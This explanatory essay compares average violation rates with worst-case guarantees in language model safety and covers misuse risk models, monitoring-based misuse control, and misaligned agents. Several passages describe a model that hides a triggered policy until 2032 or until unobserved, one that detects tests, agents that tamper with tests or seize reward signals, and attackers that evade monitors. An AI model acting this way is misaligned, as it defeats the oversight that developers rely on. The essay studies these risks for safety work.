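# Average violation rates and worst-case guarantees in language model safety

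## What a violation rate and a worst case measure

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to an input, called a prompt. The companies that build these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons, and publish how often the models refuse in tests. A typical result is that the model gave a harmless answer to 98% of the harmful requests in the test. That figure is an average over the requests the testers used, so it doesn't show whether some other request would get a harmful answer every time.

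A model's average violation rate and its worst case can differ greatly. To compare them, a tester must first specify a safety rule and a judge (a person or, more often, another program) to apply it. A violation is an output or action that breaks the rule, and the judge decides whether it does.

### Why a single prompt has a probability

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The same prompt can therefore produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer in 1,000 runs. A tester who tries the prompt once, sees a refusal and records it as safe can miss the harmful answer.

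*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces a given behavior. For a prompt x, this is p(x), the share of outputs that would be violations if a tester could sample forever. In practice, a tester estimates p(x) by counting the violations in a finite sample. The researchers sampled 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for each prompt about a dangerous substance. They sampled 500 per prompt if fewer than ten prompts about that substance had produced a violation. Many prompts had elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%, including prompts that the model refused on most tries.

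Small probabilities matter because people can try again. If one try succeeds with probability p, then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 1%, the chance of at least one violation is 10% after ten tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that nobody intervenes. A provider that suspends an account after 20 tries limits the chance to 18%. A developer can also remove nearly all of the randomness by setting the software to take the most probable token at every step. This makes p(x) practically 0 or 1, so repeating a prompt doesn't raise the chance of a violation.

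### From one prompt to all of them

The violation rate needs a second ingredient, an input distribution D, which gives the probability with which each prompt reaches the model. The rate is the average of p(x) over D:

violation rate = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x.

An average violation rate weights each prompt by how often users send it. A prompt that always produces a violation but makes up one in a billion of the prompts sent adds one billionth to the rate.

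The worst case is the maximum of p(x) over a stated set S of prompts, without weights, so an unusual prompt in S counts as much as a common one. If S is the set of questions in a particular test, a tester can try them all in an afternoon. If S is every text of up to 20 tokens, nobody can try them all, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^100 texts of exactly 20 tokens, and real prompts can run to thousands. A partial search shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst prompt it finds, so finding no bad prompts leaves the maximum unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. An upper bound on the worst case requires a worst-case guarantee, which is a proof that p(x) stays below some level for every x in S.

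Between the average and the maximum lies the tail, the small fraction of prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues describe it with a quantile, Q(n), defined as the level that only one prompt in n, drawn from D, reaches or exceeds:

P(p(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n.

Q(100) is roughly the worst prompt a tester should expect among 100 random ones, and Q(1,000,000) the worst among a million. Q(n) never falls as n grows. But it still describes random draws from D, so a prompt that ordinary users never type doesn't affect Q(n) at any n a tester could reach.

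### Two models with opposite rankings

Suppose Model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any prompt because it samples tokens at random. Model B always fails when the prompt contains a certain phrase, which appears in one prompt in a million, and never fails otherwise.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Q(1,000) | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Q(1,000,000) | 0.0001 | 1 |
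| Worst case | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Chance of a violation in one try, for someone who knows the phrase | 0.01% | 100% |
| Expected violations in a billion random prompts | 100,000 | 1,000 |

B is a hundred times safer than A on average, but anyone who knows the phrase can get a violation from B every time. The phrase gives them no advantage on A. A test with 1,000 random prompts would very probably find no violations in either model, and larger tests would make B look increasingly better than A until the phrase happened to come up.

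Model A is not safe against a patient user either. By the formula for repeated tries, a user who sends it the same request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one violation. But those requests cost money and leave a record, whereas getting a violation from B takes only one request. If the phrase is a long string that no ordinary user would write, B's violation rate falls to practically zero, but its worst case is still 1.

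The last row of the table concerns scale. Jones and colleagues contrast test sets of hundreds to thousands of prompts with deployed models that process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one per million produces about 1,000 failures a day. At the same rate, about 999 in 1,000 tests of 1,000 prompts each would find no failures. A test of that size that finds none cannot by itself rule out a rate thousands of times higher.

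For some harms, whether any violation occurs matters more than how many do. The chance of at least one violation among n prompts, each sent once, is 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(xₙ)). When all the prompts are the same, this reduces to the formula for k tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk, and in their simulations it could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability. Model A is an example, because no single prompt is likely to produce a violation but a large enough volume of traffic still does.

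### How developers obtain a published rate

To measure a violation rate, a developer collects a model's answers to a set of prompts, has a judge label each answer and reports a percentage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report published alongside the model, shows the usual format. Testers sent the model single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported the harmless response rate, the share of prompts where the answer did not facilitate the requested harm. The rate was 96.34% through the programming interface and 98.54% on Anthropic's consumer site, where the model also receives standing instructions from the company. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Claude Opus 5.5, used the same measure.

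Subtracting from 100 gives a violation rate of 3.66% for the programming interface on a test set in which every prompt is a harmful request. This rate does not apply to all of a billion daily queries, since most people ask for nothing harmful. If one query in 10,000 were a request of this kind, a billion queries would include 100,000 of them and lead to about 3,660 violations. That estimate would be for the model alone, because Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, that it uses in service.

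OpenAI's recent system cards show how much the result depends on the choice of D. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations from an earlier model's recent traffic, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each and labelled the results automatically. This estimates the rate in something close to ordinary use, though OpenAI notes that traffic drifts over time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported on conversations it had picked because its existing models handled them badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Comparing a figure from one kind of test with a figure from the other would reveal very little about which model was safer. Scores from simulated scenarios also need caution. In Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, an auditing program generated 1,160 simulated conversations per model from 290 starting instructions.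 Anthropic advised readers not to rely on the absolute scores, which depended heavily on the choice of scenarios, and considered comparisons between models on the same scenarios more informative.

Judges can count acceptable outputs as violations or miss harmful ones. OpenAI traced one of GPT-5.5's scores to requests to translate text with disallowed content, which do not break its policies. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues counted only one specific harmful sentence because they could calculate its probability without sampling. They point out that this misses every rewording. A margin of error, such as the ±0.16 points Anthropic attaches to its 96.34%, describes statistical noise, not how much the figure would change with a different judge or set of prompts.

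The number of attempts is also part of the definition. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in attacking models, reports its results on chemical and biological misuse as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Converting that figure into the chance of success within 100 attempts requires knowing how the failures are spread across prompts. Suppose the average over a set of attack prompts is 1%. If every prompt works 1% of the time, repeating any one of them 100 times gives a 63% chance of at least one success. If instead one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do, repeating a randomly picked prompt leaves the chance at 1%, but trying each prompt once finds the one that works.

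Safety training also optimizes an average. Developers adjust the model to reproduce, on average, the refusals in a collection of examples, or to earn a higher average score from people or from a program that imitates their preferences. A prompt that is rare or missing in the training material adds almost nothing to that average, so training has little direct effect on how the model responds to it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, counts expected reward, along with benchmark scores and mean accuracy, among the average-case measures central to mainstream AI research, and argues that safety research should bound the worst case instead. The training objective alone does not determine how well good behavior on the training examples carries over to rare prompts, so this has to be tested.

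### Who or what picks the inputs

Whether the average or the maximum is the better guide depends on how prompts reach the model. The violation rate is best suited to ordinary use at scale. Millions of people write prompts for their own purposes, and hardly any are looking for a failure, so the developer can treat the traffic as random draws from D. The expected number of violations is then the rate times the number of prompts. The main threat to this calculation is distribution shift, where the prompts in use differ from those in the test, as when customers use the model in a field that no tester had considered.

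An attacker picks inputs that are likely to cause a violation, rather than drawing them at random, and learns from each refusal. Some tests imitate this. In Anthropic's internal test of cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 5, a second language model without safety training plays the attacker. It has up to 400 calls to the protected model, is told when the safeguards block it, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation. Its success rate measures what this attacker finds within 400 calls, which is neither the violation rate under ordinary use nor the worst case. A cleverer attacker with 400 calls, or the same one with 40,000, might find more. Jones and colleagues also mention the opposite error, in which a search finds failures so rare that they would never occur in practice.

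The least obvious case is an optimizing process that favors violations even though nobody wants them. Suppose a company has a model write many candidate solutions to a programming task and keeps the one that scores highest on an automatic test. One candidate in 1,000 tampers with the test, which breaks the rules, and a candidate that tampers always gets the top score. If the company takes a single candidate, the chance of a violation is 0.1%. If it keeps the best of 100, the chance is 9.5%, and with the best of 1,000 it is 63%. The calculation is the same as for an attacker who makes k tries at one prompt, except that here the scoring rule selects the violation. Selection pressure is how strongly a person or process favors some inputs or plans over a random draw. In this example it rises with the number of candidates, while the violation rate per randomly drawn candidate stays at 0.1%.

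## Which statistic matters for misuse

The harm that people do with a language model depends on who tries to misuse it, how hard they try and how much damage they do if they succeed. A violation rate covers only part of this. The expected harm in a year is a sum over everyone who might misuse the model:

expected harm = Σ aᵢ · sᵢ · hᵢ, summed over all actors i.

Here aᵢ is the probability that actor i tries, sᵢ is the probability that the actor succeeds within a budget of time, money and attempts, and hᵢ is the harm that a success causes. Nobody can list every actor, so analysts group them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. *Harmonizing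 AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the success probability and the harm for each route to harm, then adds the results.

Only the harm that the model adds should count. If an actor would have succeeded with a search engine, a harmful answer does not change the outcome. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate the expected damage with the AI assistant deployed and subtract the expected damage without it.

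### Petty fraud and catastrophe

An example with invented numbers shows how the sum differs between common and catastrophic misuse. Suppose a million people a year each ask a model once for a fraudulent message, and each message it writes costs a victim $50. Ten groups could also use the model's help to cause a $10 billion disaster, and each has a 10% chance of trying in a given year. Model C complies with 2% of ordinary harmful requests and Model D with 0.2%. The ten groups instead search for inputs that make the model comply, and a group that tries has a 5% chance of causing the disaster with C's help and a 30% chance with D's.

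| Invented example | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate on ordinary harmful requests | 2% | 0.2% |
| Success probability of a group that tries | 5% | 30% |
| Expected harm from petty fraud | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Expected harm from the disaster | $500 million | $3 billion |

Choosing D over C prevents 90% of the fraud and makes the disaster six times as likely. Fraudsters who search for weaknesses barely affect the reduction in fraud. If 1,000 of them could get a message out of D every time, they would add $50,000 in fraud, bringing D's total to only 15% of C's. For petty fraud, then, halving the violation rate roughly halves the harm. A rate measured on real traffic also includes the persistent fraudsters, in proportion to how many violations they get.

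The ten groups are almost invisible in the same average. If one of them sends 1,000 of the ten billion prompts a model answers in a year, it can change the overall rate by at most 0.00001 percentage points.

For a real model, the dollar figures would be hard to defend. Anterola and colleagues describe the parameters of their cyber model as their own priors, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. The experts Murray and colleagues consulted varied far more in their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage than in their estimates of probabilities. But comparing C and D doesn't require most of these figures. Both models face the same ten groups and the same possible disaster, so those factors cancel, and the ratio of expected harms is the ratio of success probabilities, 30 to 5. To rank the two models, a developer needs an estimate of sᵢ for determined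 groups, which an average over ordinary requests doesn't provide.

### The case that chosen inputs decide

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked whether models trained to be harmless stay harmless when a user constructs inputs to make them fail. Existing automated attacks mostly failed against a text model with safety training. But the attacks also failed in test cases where the researchers knew from a brute-force search that a harmful input existed, so a failed attack was weak evidence that there was no such input. They also argued that if advanced models pose an existential risk, as some researchers believe, an attack that made such a model misaligned even once would be devastating.

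In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the nonprofit FAR.AI claimed more broadly that, to its researchers' knowledge, no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. They had found weaknesses even in a Go program that plays better than any human, so high average ability was no protection. They gave a 20% probability that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) arrived, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would.

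In terms of the sum, the argument is that sᵢ will be high for any well-funded actor if the model has inputs that reliably produce violations. A low violation rate on unselected prompts is then almost irrelevant for a catastrophic harm.

This reasoning is sound for catastrophic harms, but the 2023 experiments measured something much milder. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as harmful if it contained a word from a list of toxic words, because a program can check for that. One more swear word does almost no damage, so the average would have been the better guide for that harm. They also looked for any input that worked, without considering a particular adversary, so their results bear on the worst case and not on what a given group could find with its resources. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable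 Objectives*, consider unconstrained attackers more useful for checking whether a test works than for modeling real threats. The FAR.AI researchers would consider the problem solved once nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could still trick it into giving away 10% more in a trade.

Nicholas Carlini has since become more pessimistic about achieving worst-case robustness, though he still thinks developers should want it. In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers about slightly altered images that fool image classifiers, yet the best defenses had hardly improved in four years. He advised the alignment researchers in his audience to choose problems that don't require solving this one first. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang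 and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-authored, argues that the problem is even harder for language models, because nobody can formally define a harmful output or meaningfully limit what an attacker may type. If this is right, developers who wait for a model that withstands every input an attacker might choose may never get one.

### The case for catching attackers instead

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris think a company can prevent catastrophic misuse without a robust model, as long as customers can reach the model only through the company's own service. Their 2024 proposal, Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, assumes that people who aren't top experts would need hundreds or thousands of answers to build a biological weapon. The company would remove the relevant biology from its main model's training data and offer a second model with that knowledge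 to customers who had proved their identity, at perhaps five times the price. Several different monitoring programs would score every request, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. After one confirmed case of misuse, the company would permanently ban the customer and report them to the FBI.

The attacker has to escape notice every time, while the company has to notice only once. Suppose that a weapon takes 100 requests and that the monitoring catches each one with a probability of just 5%. The chance of catching the attacker before the last request is

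1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%.

Redwood Research raises the objection that more than 200 people might try, and one could get lucky. With exactly 200 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. The proposed answer is to require the company to shut the service down or greatly strengthen the monitoring once the FBI has more than three open investigations. If the attackers come one after another and the company acts at once, an attacker gets through before the rule applies only if one of the first four gets through, which has about a 2% chance. The rule would help much less if many attackers worked at the same time.

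A harder problem is that the calculation treats the 100 requests as independent. Suppose the monitors flag every request from 5% of attackers and never flag the rest, who have found wording that the monitors miss. The average catch rate per request is still 5%, but the company now catches 5% of attackers instead of 99.4%. The proposal thus moves the worst-case problem from the model to the monitors. It relies on the monitors differing in design and on attackers being unable to practise against them without risking a ban. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models, which anyone can download, to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Redwood Research allows for this in its acceptance test. Biology and language-model experts, who are free to rehearse on open models, try to make about 50 varied requests without a very high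 chance of detection. Because the experts choose their inputs and work within a budget, a low violation rate on a benchmark would not be enough to pass the test.

The number of answers an attacker needs matters even more. At a 5% catch rate, an attacker who needs 30 answers has a 79% chance of being caught, compared with 5% for one who needs a single answer. The essay concedes that its conclusion may depend on this number, though it doubts that a few very good answers would help much with a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues accept a similar limit, saying their argument is difficult to make for threats that need only a few requests. In their simulation, a new attack disables all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, while the developer needs one month to respond. They leave faster threats as an open problem.

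Cybercrime looked easier to contain in 2024, because thousands of people already hack for pay and a model would mostly make their work cheaper. Redwood Research suggests that keeping damages below $100 million might only require keeping criminal requests below 100,000, or $1,000 in damage per request. The estimate assumes that models assist hackers rather than replace them. In results compared by Anterola and colleagues, no model from before 2026 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so in six of ten attempts. A model that can carry out a whole intrusion by itself could do serious damage in a few sessions, and a limit of 100,000 requests would then offer little protection.

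### What refusals cost and what answers add

Making a model refuse more often is another way to lower the worst case, but a model that refuses everything is, as Rando and colleagues note, safe and useless. Most people who ask about a dangerous subject have an ordinary reason. If one biology question in 100,000 comes from an attacker, a filter that blocks 2% of honest questions turns away about 2,000 of them for every question an attacker asks. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by the research organization GovAI, gives the example of a restriction on violent content that also prevents a model from analysing fiction. GovAI prefers more targeted measures where they suffice but accepts blunt restrictions when the possible harm is severe. That seems right, because preventing an epidemic justifies leaving 2,000 honest questions unanswered, while preventing one rude message does not. Companies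 can also reduce the number of honest users they turn away. Redwood Research suggests that human auditors could read the most suspicious 0.2% of requests while the company passes the top 2% to a weaker model, so that many honest users would still get an answer.

One harmful answer may add little to what an attacker could already find or do, which is a good reason not to read every violation in a weapons benchmark as a step towards a weapon. But this doesn't make the average violation rate any more useful. If single answers add little, what matters is whether an attacker gets enough help to finish a project, and a benchmark of separate questions doesn't measure how often that happens.

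### Open-weight models

Bans and monitoring don't work once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Users can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't ban them, record their failed attempts, or take the model back. Redwood Research says its approach does not help here. A reader raised the point in a comment on the LessWrong forum version of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, and Greenblatt replied that he hoped to prevent the release of such models.

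Users can also change an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse protections against misuse. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and resistance to tampering can at best make this more laborious.

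The worst case over all prompts is too weak a standard for open-weight models, because an attacker can alter the weights. Even a proof that no prompt could produce a violation would apply only to the weights as published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing what open-weight models can do after malicious fine-tuning. Developers seldom run such tests, and researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst result rigorously. Evidence in the 2025 update suggests that removing dangerous material before training is more durable than training a model to refuse, since the attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge.

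Open weights remain a concern even though, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. However, those actors already contribute most of the expected harm from catastrophic misuse. Petty misusers don't need the skill themselves, because one skilled person can publish a modified copy for others to download, as the framework also warns. It concludes that developers should act at lower levels of dangerous capability when they plan to release the weights.

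*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights misses the real weakness. It cites an experiment that compromised a closed model's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. Companies that sell fine-tuning share this weakness, but they keep control of the weights and can refuse a job or suspend a customer. Redwood Research suggests offering fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts. How much such restrictions achieve depends on how many dangerous actors they keep out. In the illustrative cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep expected yearly harm below $1 billion. They don't claim that any existing system does this.

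### Matching the statistic to the misuse

A developer needs a separate figure for each kind of harm. Schwinn and colleagues criticize benchmarks that merge copyright infringement, toxicity and other concerns into one robustness score, partly because some models were never meant to avoid all of them. In a merged score, many blocked insults could also outweigh one response that gives a usable route to a weapon.

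| Misuse | Most useful statistic |
|---|---|
| Harassment, petty fraud and similar harms through a company's service | Violation rate on real traffic, multiplied by the number of requests |
| Cybercrime in which the model saves hackers labor | Total number of criminal requests that the model fulfils, including those from accounts the company later bans |
| Catastrophic misuse that takes many answers | Probability that a skilled attacker finishes the whole project before the company intervenes |
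| Catastrophic misuse that takes only a few answers | Highest elicitation probability that a skilled attacker can find within a realistic budget |
| Catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model | What a well-resourced attacker can do with the model after fine-tuning it |

The developer of an open-weight model has no traffic in which to measure petty misuse, so it would have to test the modified copies that people download.

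A statistic that involves an attacker is only as reliable as the testers who play the attacker. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring testers who are more skilled than the novices who might misuse the model, giving them at least the same resources as those novices, and paying them large sums for getting past the safeguards.

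## Which statistic matters for a misaligned agent

A misaligned agent is a model that acts over many steps to pursue a goal its developers and users did not intend. It can do harm without an attacker choosing its inputs, so an attacker's success rate doesn't fully measure how dangerous it is. A low violation rate is more reassuring if people can undo the agent's mistakes.

### When people can correct mistakes

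In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. In that case, they care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Suppose a shop's agent handles a million refund requests a year, gets one in 10,000 wrong and loses $50 each time. The shop loses $5,000 a year, and halving the error rate halves the loss. Distribution shift makes little difference here. If customers start asking about a new product, the agent may do badly for a week, but that week's losses are small and the developers retrain it on the new requests.

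Christiano also states the idea mathematically. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the value of the outcome, k the number of decisions that pass before developers can train on the results of the first, and T the total number of decisions. The low-stakes goal is for the system to fall short of an aligned one by no more than a constant times

ρk√T.

To derive this, he assigns each decision the loss it would cause if every later decision were aligned, so the total shortfall is the sum of these losses. Known results about learning from a stream of data then limit how fast the sum can grow. With ρ = $1 and k = 1,000, and leaving out the constant, the limit is $10 million after 100 million decisions, or ten cents per decision. After ten billion decisions, it is $100 million, or one cent per decision.

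The known results apply to convex training problems, in which a learner that keeps moving downhill always reaches the best solution. Neural networks don't have this property, though Christiano expects them to behave similarly. The argument also assumes that developers can score decisions correctly. If they can't, he warns that the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands, even though no single decision matters much. A low rate of visible errors would not protect against that.

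The low-stakes condition fails if AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources from people. It also fails if one action can destroy something irreplaceable. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year at a hospital, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently erasing the patient records. The chance of losing the records within a year is 63%, and retraining the agent afterwards won't bring them back. To get that chance below 1%, the developer must reduce the failure rate to about one in 100 million actions.

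If such accidents happen at random, the violation rate is still the right statistic, although the developer has to know it very precisely. The rate is misleading when the bad actions are concentrated in situations that the tests didn't include.

### A model that waits for 2032

In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton (2025) of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center imagines a model that works out the current year from every input, for instance from the dates on newspaper articles. The model behaves as its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different. Its policy is conditional, meaning that a feature of the input switches it from one kind of behavior to another.

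The model's violation rate on today's inputs is zero, and a larger sample of today's inputs would also show zero violations. The testers could change the dates on old articles to imitate inputs from 2032, but Hilton expects an intelligent model to notice inconsistencies, such as an implausible president, and conclude that somebody is testing it. The testers would have to describe the world of 2032 convincingly without knowing what will happen by then. When 2032 arrives, the model will receive genuine inputs from that year, and every copy will change its behavior at about the same time.

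Even if the testers knew that a trigger existed, they might not be able to produce it. Hilton compares the problem to a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits and is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Suppose a model misbehaves only if the hash of its input begins with 64 binary zeros. The model can check this almost instantly, but a tester who can only guess would need about 2^64 attempts on average, which takes 585 years at a billion attempts per second. Hilton therefore studies ways to estimate the probability of a trigger from a model's internals, without having to find the input.

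The year 2032 stands in for any sign that misbehavior would succeed. For example, an agent might misbehave only if it has access to the money it wants and nobody is checking its work. Developers can't safely run a test in which a catastrophe would really succeed, so every safe test differs from the dangerous case in at least one way. If the agent can detect the difference, it can pass every test. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris writes that a powerful misaligned model would probably wait to misbehave until its developers had connected it to the internet, which they would want to do anyway to make money from it.

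The agent doesn't have to be certain that an opportunity is real before it misbehaves. Suppose it values a success at 1 and getting caught at −99. Misbehaving is worthwhile only if it estimates the chance that the opportunity is real at above 99%. If its estimates are accurate, at most one in 100 of the situations in which it misbehaves will be a test. Developers would then see no more than one violation in testing for every 99 in use.

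Passing such tests therefore does little to change the relative odds that a model has good intentions or is waiting to misbehave, because both kinds of model would pass. Hilton's example doesn't show what those odds should be. Researchers have deliberately trained models to respond to triggers, but this doesn't establish how often ordinary training would produce a conditional policy.

### Searching for plans with an imperfect evaluator

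An agent can also choose a harmful plan because it searches widely using a flawed evaluator, which might be a person, a second program or part of the agent itself. Suppose the evaluator scores each plan as its true value plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score of a randomly chosen plan is right on average, but the largest error among several plans grows with the number of plans.

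| Plans compared | Average size of the largest error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If all the plans are equally good, the agent that picks the highest score picks the plan the evaluator overrates most. Statisticians and decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. From the first row to the last, only the number of plans the agent compares changes, not the evaluator's accuracy. The evaluator's average error of 0 doesn't measure its error on the plan the agent will pick.

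Larger errors don't always make the outcome worse. If the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, the winning plan's true value is on average half its score. The highest-scoring of 100 plans has a score of about 3.5 and a true value of 1.8, while the highest-scoring of a million has a score of 6.9 and a true value of 3.4. The agent overestimates its plan by more after the larger search, but it also finds a better plan.

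The danger comes from plans whose scores are wrong by far more than a bell curve would predict. Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that the evaluator mistakenly gives a score of 20, far above the score of any ordinary plan. An agent that compares 100 plans has a 0.01% chance of picking a disaster, and one that compares a million has a 63% chance. A developer who checked the evaluator on 1,000 random plans would almost certainly find none of these disasters.

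Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument by comparison with computer security. A security expert in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input. About 10^2,400 different inputs are possible, and 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one deliberately. When the other speaker concludes that the difficulty comes from having a clever opponent, the expert replies, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part."

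*AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, the online reference site where Yudkowsky published much of his work on the subject, gives examples that involve no opponent. AIXI is a mathematical design for an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get even more reward by taking over the signal itself. This behavior would follow from the design, which contains no other goal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI system rewarded for compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. According to the article, it would score far higher by arranging to receive encrypted streams of zeros and then revealing the key, which would make the data trivial to compress.

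Both mistakes came from considering plans that people would naturally think of, rather than the plan with the highest possible score. The article compares this with the difference between building a bridge, where an engineer needs to find one design that stays up, and making a secure code, which has to survive every attack an opponent can think of.

The selection pressure on an evaluator depends on how developers use it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a "helper" system that supervises it if the helper's output serves as the main system's training signal. The risk is smaller if the main system is trained towards a goal largely unrelated to the helper's verdict, as when the helper only inspects the main system's internal workings. The risk is higher if the main system is more capable or has more computing power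 to find weaknesses. Two evaluators with the same average error can therefore have very different chances of failing.

### New tools and new powers

A well-tested agent may also meet dangerous situations because its owners give it more to do. In Christiano's terms, a new tool can raise ρ, the most that one decision can change, and faster operation can raise k, the number of decisions before retraining. An agent that can refund at most $100 per decision can lose at most $100,000 in the 1,000 decisions it makes between retrainings. If its owners let the same model move $1 million at a time and it makes 10,000 decisions between retrainings, the limit rises to $10 billion. The model could have the same violation rate in both jobs, but the second may no longer be low-stakes.

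The violation rate may well change too. Training can teach an agent to be careful in the situations it has met without making it equally careful in others. As the agent takes on more responsibility, it will reach the bad situations without anyone searching for them. Earlier tests covered an agent that could do less damage, so they are least informative about the situations where a failure would do the most harm.

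Gradual progress gives people a chance to learn from smaller failures, as they did with cars. But according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a sudden jump in AI ability, equivalent to five years' progress in one year, could skip the smaller failures that would have prompted regulation or safety improvements. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) Retraining works as Christiano describes only if the early mistakes in a new situation are small enough to survive.

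Yudkowsky proposes making safety independent of the speed of progress. The MIRI dialogue recommends that a system which discovers a new capability wait for an operator to approve its use, rather than continue until somebody presses a stop button. The system could also measure its own improvement and suspend itself after improving by a set amount. These rules would give developers time to test the agent in its new situation, but they don't help if the operator can't tell which capabilities are dangerous, or if the agent is misaligned and hides them.

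### Why good values might protect themselves

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the worry about imperfect evaluators rests on a mistaken picture of how agents work. Turner's *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022) compares two imaginary children, one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard and one who wants to work hard. The first child looks for whichever plan gets the best verdict, so to keep him honest, his mother's judgment must be right about every plan he could think of. The second child has no reason to look for a plan that fools anyone.

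In Turner's account, a value is a set of influences on decisions, which he calls a shard. A person who values candy has thousands of small habits of thought, such as noticing candy when hungry. Removing one habit, or changing how hungry the person must be before it takes effect, would not stop the person from valuing candy. The habits guide the search for plans and aren't a score that another part of the mind tries to maximize, so they don't need to give the right answer for every conceivable plan.

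Turner applies this to an AI system that values making diamonds. Some plan could probably trick such a system, such as one that involves simulating a manipulative superintelligence. But if the system can predict the results of its own thinking, it will expect that plan to produce few diamonds and won't pursue it. Turner also describes a man who is kind except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself and is elsewhere, he will stay away from the house and try to change, so his worst-case behavior, though terrible, may never occur.

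Turner expects an agent to make some mistakes from the optimizer's curse, because it will overrate some plans, but he replies that "a small error is not the same as a maximal error." In the table above, this is roughly the difference between comparing 100 familiar plans and searching a million strange ones for the highest score. He also accepts that a superintelligent agent that cared about paperclips and not about people would be deadly, but his argument is about an agent that already has good values.

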